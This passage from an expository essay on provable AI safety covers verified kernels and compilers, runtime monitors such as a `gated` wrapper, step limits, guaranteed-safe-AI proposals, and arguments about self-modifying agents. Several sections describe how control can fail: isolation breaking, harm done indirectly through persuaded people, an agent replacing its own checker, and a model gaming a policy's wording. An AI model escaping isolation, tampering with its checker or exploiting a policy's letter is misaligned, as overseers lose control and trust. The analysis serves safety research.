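Researchers can also prove a single important program correct once, in great detail. They have done this for seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system kernel reduced to its essentials), and for CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. CompCert's main theorem is that if the compiler translates a program without reporting an error, the machine code does only what the C program allows, except where the C program has no defined behaviour. A proof about a C program then carries over to the code that runs. CompCert doesn't make programs safe, though, because if the C program presses the button, the machine code will too.

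| System | What the proof or check covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | the program obeys the published policy | the policy is adequate; the proof checker and hardware work |
| eBPF verifier | the program stops, stays within permitted memory and cannot deadlock | the verifier has no bugs; the kernel functions that the program calls are safe |
| seL4 | the C code does exactly what its specification says | about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct; the hardware works |
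| CompCert | the machine code does only what the C program allows | the compiler has read the program correctly; the assembler and linker work |

The figures for seL4 come from seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and apply to one type of processor. According to the same page, the confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so information might still leak from one program to another through how long an operation takes. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where mistakes could still enter CompCert, including the mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor, and the way the compiler calls outside algorithms.

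In practice, defects have appeared in code the proofs don't cover, as one would expect. seL4's developers report no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code. Researchers who tested CompCert on random programs for about six years of processor time found no case in which its 2011 development version produced wrong code. Every other compiler they tested produced wrong code at least once.

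### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

An overseer who uses `gated` knows that a press will not get through, but not what the agent inside will choose. Software that intercepts forbidden actions in this way is called a runtime monitor. It acts while the agent runs, so the overseer doesn't have to predict the agent's choice.

An enforced step limit works similarly. If something reliably stops a program after a million steps, the overseer only has to determine whether it presses within that time, which is decidable. Ethereum, a network that runs programs for its users, limits the computation in every transaction this way. Pérez-Acle points out that, in the worst case, a monitor also needs little more computation than even the best always-correct advance check, which would take about as long as running the program in isolation.

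The guarantee holds only if `run_for` isolates the agent. When isolation fails, as it did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a proof about the last three lines of `gated` is still true, but it no longer guarantees the agent's behaviour.

Monitors have other limits. They must detect a harmful action when it happens, which is easy when the agent presses a button itself but hard when it sends an email that persuades someone else to press it. Interrupting an agent can also do damage, for example if it has taken a customer's payment but not yet sent the order. Finally, a monitor can replace a bad answer with "wait" but cannot supply a good one.

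### What simple lists leave out

Pérez-Acle measured what share of safe programs a very simple list admits. He took all 2,744 deterministic machines of a certain kind with three states and worked out exactly which ones obeyed the rule against a forbidden operation; 1,850 did. A list of machines that do not contain the forbidden operation at all admitted 71.9 per cent of those 1,850. With five states there were about 5.2 million machines, and the list admitted 47.3 per cent of the safe ones. For the rule about keeping a secret, a list of machines that publish nothing admitted a smaller share of the safe machines, 35.3 per cent with three states and 10.9 per cent with five.

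Pérez-Acle stresses that none of this loss comes from undecidability, since a better procedure can classify all these machines exactly. The losses also depend on which programs one counts. In another experiment, he tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. More careful methods, which never gave a wrong verdict, certified 98.2 per cent of them for the rule against the forbidden operation.

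The share of programs that a list admits is also a poor measure of how many safe behaviours it rules out. If a program never presses the button, replacing each instruction to press with one to wait doesn't change its behaviour, because the program never reached those instructions. The list admits the program once they are replaced. A language without an instruction for pressing can therefore express every behaviour that never includes a press. A programmer can make the replacement without knowing whether the original was safe, because the new version is safe either way.

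Any checkable guarantee that a program always answers excludes some behaviour that would meet the requirement, whereas forbidding a known operation need not exclude any safe behaviour. The proof is again Cantor's diagonal argument. Suppose a checkable list contains only programs that always answer with a number. We can write a program that, on request *n*, runs the *n*th program on the list on that same request and adds 1 to its answer. The new program always answers, but its answer to request *n* differs from the *n*th program's, so no program on the list behaves the same way.

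### Melo and colleagues' proposal

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from parts with proved properties, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished system. Developers would start with a finite set of models proved to have a given property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Any system they build from these also has the property.

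The suitable operations depend on the property. If two programs each stop on every input, a program that runs one after the other also stops on every input, but a program that repeats one of them without limit does not. If neither program ever presses, neither combination does. Harmlessness is much harder to preserve. A program that looks up a password and a program that publishes whatever text it receives may each be harmless, but running the second on the output of the first reveals the password.

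An overseer who receives only the finished system may also be unable to tell whether its developers built it from approved parts. Pérez-Acle notes that a procedure can sometimes generate every member of a set even though no procedure can tell whether any given item belongs to it. The developers can solve this by handing over a record of the construction, which serves as a proof.

Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to be certain to stop. They argue that this makes other properties decidable, though not necessarily practical to decide. But stopping on every input doesn't guarantee decidability. For example, an agent could receive a number *n*, run some program for *n* steps, and press if the program has finished by then. This agent always stops, but deciding whether any number makes it press means solving the halting problem for that program. Melo and colleagues avoid this in their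 main example by fixing the length of the input. A fixed step limit also works, because the agent can then read only a limited amount of input.

They suggest 2⁸⁰ as a tractable limit, far below the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with a million bits of memory. Even this limit is generous, since a million computers each running a billion steps per second would need about 38 years to replay 2⁸⁰ steps for a single input.

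For everyday use, Melo and colleagues prefer a filter like `gated`. A program called the judge approves or rejects each output of the network, and the software replaces any rejected output with an approved one. This guarantees that the system always satisfies the judge, but they acknowledge that the judge itself is the main difficulty. They also warn that checking one output at a time gives no such guarantee for an agent that calls the model repeatedly. They don't claim that stopping makes a system aligned.

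### Guaranteed safe AI

Melo and colleagues present their work as support for Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argue that provably safe systems are the only viable path to controllable general AI. A broader version of this programme appeared in 2024, when David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose that a safe system needs three things:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world;
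- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a limit on probability, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million. In the same year, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed Safeguarded AI, a research programme led by Dalrymple, with £59 million.

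The drone controller in the 2026 verification competition is a tiny network that shows the approach working on a small scale. The world model is a set of equations for the drone's motion, and the specification is that the drone stays stable.

Critics object that nobody can specify harm. Melo and colleagues mention arguments that human values may contain contradictions, in which case no program could judge outputs by them. Supporters can answer that a specification doesn't have to define harm in general. One for a power station might only require that certain temperatures stay within limits that engineers already write down. This answer works for a system with one job and few ways to affect anything else. But a general assistant can do harm in ways that no such list covers, so proving that it met the specification would not rule out most of the harm it could do.

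Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. seL4's developers write that there will "always be some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world", even for a microkernel. But a model can be useful without being exact. For example, a proof about a drone can cover every wind speed up to some limit, and a monitor that detects stronger wind can hand control to a simpler system that lands the drone. This works when the limit is easy to measure and a safe fallback exists. For an agent that writes to people, nobody has a model broad enough to include everything they might do in reply and still precise enough to prove much.

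### What AI-written proofs have changed

seL4's page on assumptions divides the work between people, who are good at creating proofs, and computers, which are very good at checking them. By 2026, AI systems had taken over part of the human share, as in Duclaux and colleagues' work on program games, where AI agents wrote most of the formal proofs.

This bears on the difficulty that Necula and Lee reported in 1996. If a language model can write a program together with a proof that the program obeys a policy, an overseer can run the program safely without understanding the model. The overseer checks the model's output instead of predicting it. The method suits actions that have a precise policy, such as reading files or using memory.

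Even there, people have to agree on the policy. The programme of the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) includes a talk on proofs for eBPF programs and whether developers could maintain one shared safety policy. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to agree on a policy, and it may make mistakes in the policy matter more. A model that searches extensively for a program with an acceptable proof may find one that satisfies the policy as written but does something its writers would never have allowed.

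AI-written proofs have so far helped less in predicting the behaviour of AI models themselves. Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about programs a few lines long that were written so people could reason about them. The weights of a language model give neither people nor AIs a comparable starting point for a proof.

### Does generality rule out provable safety?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no approach of this kind can work for a truly general AI, which he defines as one that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. He concludes that generality conflicts with certifiable safety because Rice's theorem applies to the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

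That conclusion holds only if the system's harmful actions can depend on the result of any computation. The ability to run any program is not enough, as with Alfonseca and colleagues' superintelligence. The diagonal argument about lists showed that generality does conflict with a guarantee that the system always answers. Whether generality conflicts with safety therefore depends on which rule the system has to obey.

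Gumbau Mezquita also replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that a procedure can check one fixed finite system, but cites a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no procedure can decide, for every specification, whether it holds in all finite systems. The theorem is correct, but a developer who limits a system's memory does not need a guarantee that covers systems of every size. It also does not imply that any particular specification is hard to prove.

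His main new result concerns self-modification. Suppose a computable rule turns each version of a system into the next, and the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour. He asks whether a version and its successor agree on a safety property, meaning that both have it or both lack it. Whether they agree depends only on the current version's behaviour, so if some versions agree with their successors and others don't, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can always tell which do.

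This does not imply, as he infers, that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe even when an overseer knows the current one is. His example shows why. A version counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the next version returns an answer for at most one input, 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is always right. The only difficulty is finding out whether the current version is safe, which the overseer is assumed to know already.

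A weaker claim still holds, which is that knowing an agent's current version is safe may not let us predict what the next version will do. Suppose the current version only prints the description of some program, and the next version runs that program and presses the button if the program finishes. The current version is safe whatever the program is, but predicting whether the next one will press the button means solving the halting problem. Like Alfonseca and colleagues' `HaltHarm`, the example works only because the successor may run any program and then press the button.

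Developers can restrict modification so that this cannot happen. If every version runs inside `gated` and no version can change `gated`, none will ever press, however much the agent inside changes. Developers can also install a new version only if it comes with a proof that it is safe, and keep the old one running until the check is complete. Gumbau Mezquita, who considers both kinds of restriction, grants that his theorem does not apply if Φ allows only suitable modifications, but says that the system then gives up some capacity to improve itself. A ban on one known operation can take away as little as that operation, but a proof requirement may take away more, since the system would have to forgo improvements whose safety nobody can prove.

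Gumbau Mezquita further argues that a supervisor must be as general as the system it checks, and so needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. Proof-carrying code is a counterexample, because the checker only has to follow the steps of the proof and can be much simpler than whatever wrote the program and the proof. He assumes that a weaker supervisor sees only how a system behaves on a limited set of inputs, but the one-sentence proof that *n* is always even covers an endless run without testing any of it.

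The agent must not be able to modify or replace its checker. If it could replace the checker, it would need a reason to trust the new one. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the agent could not use its own proof system to show that a new checker based on the same system is reliable. An overseer who keeps one fixed checker outside the agent does not need that proof.
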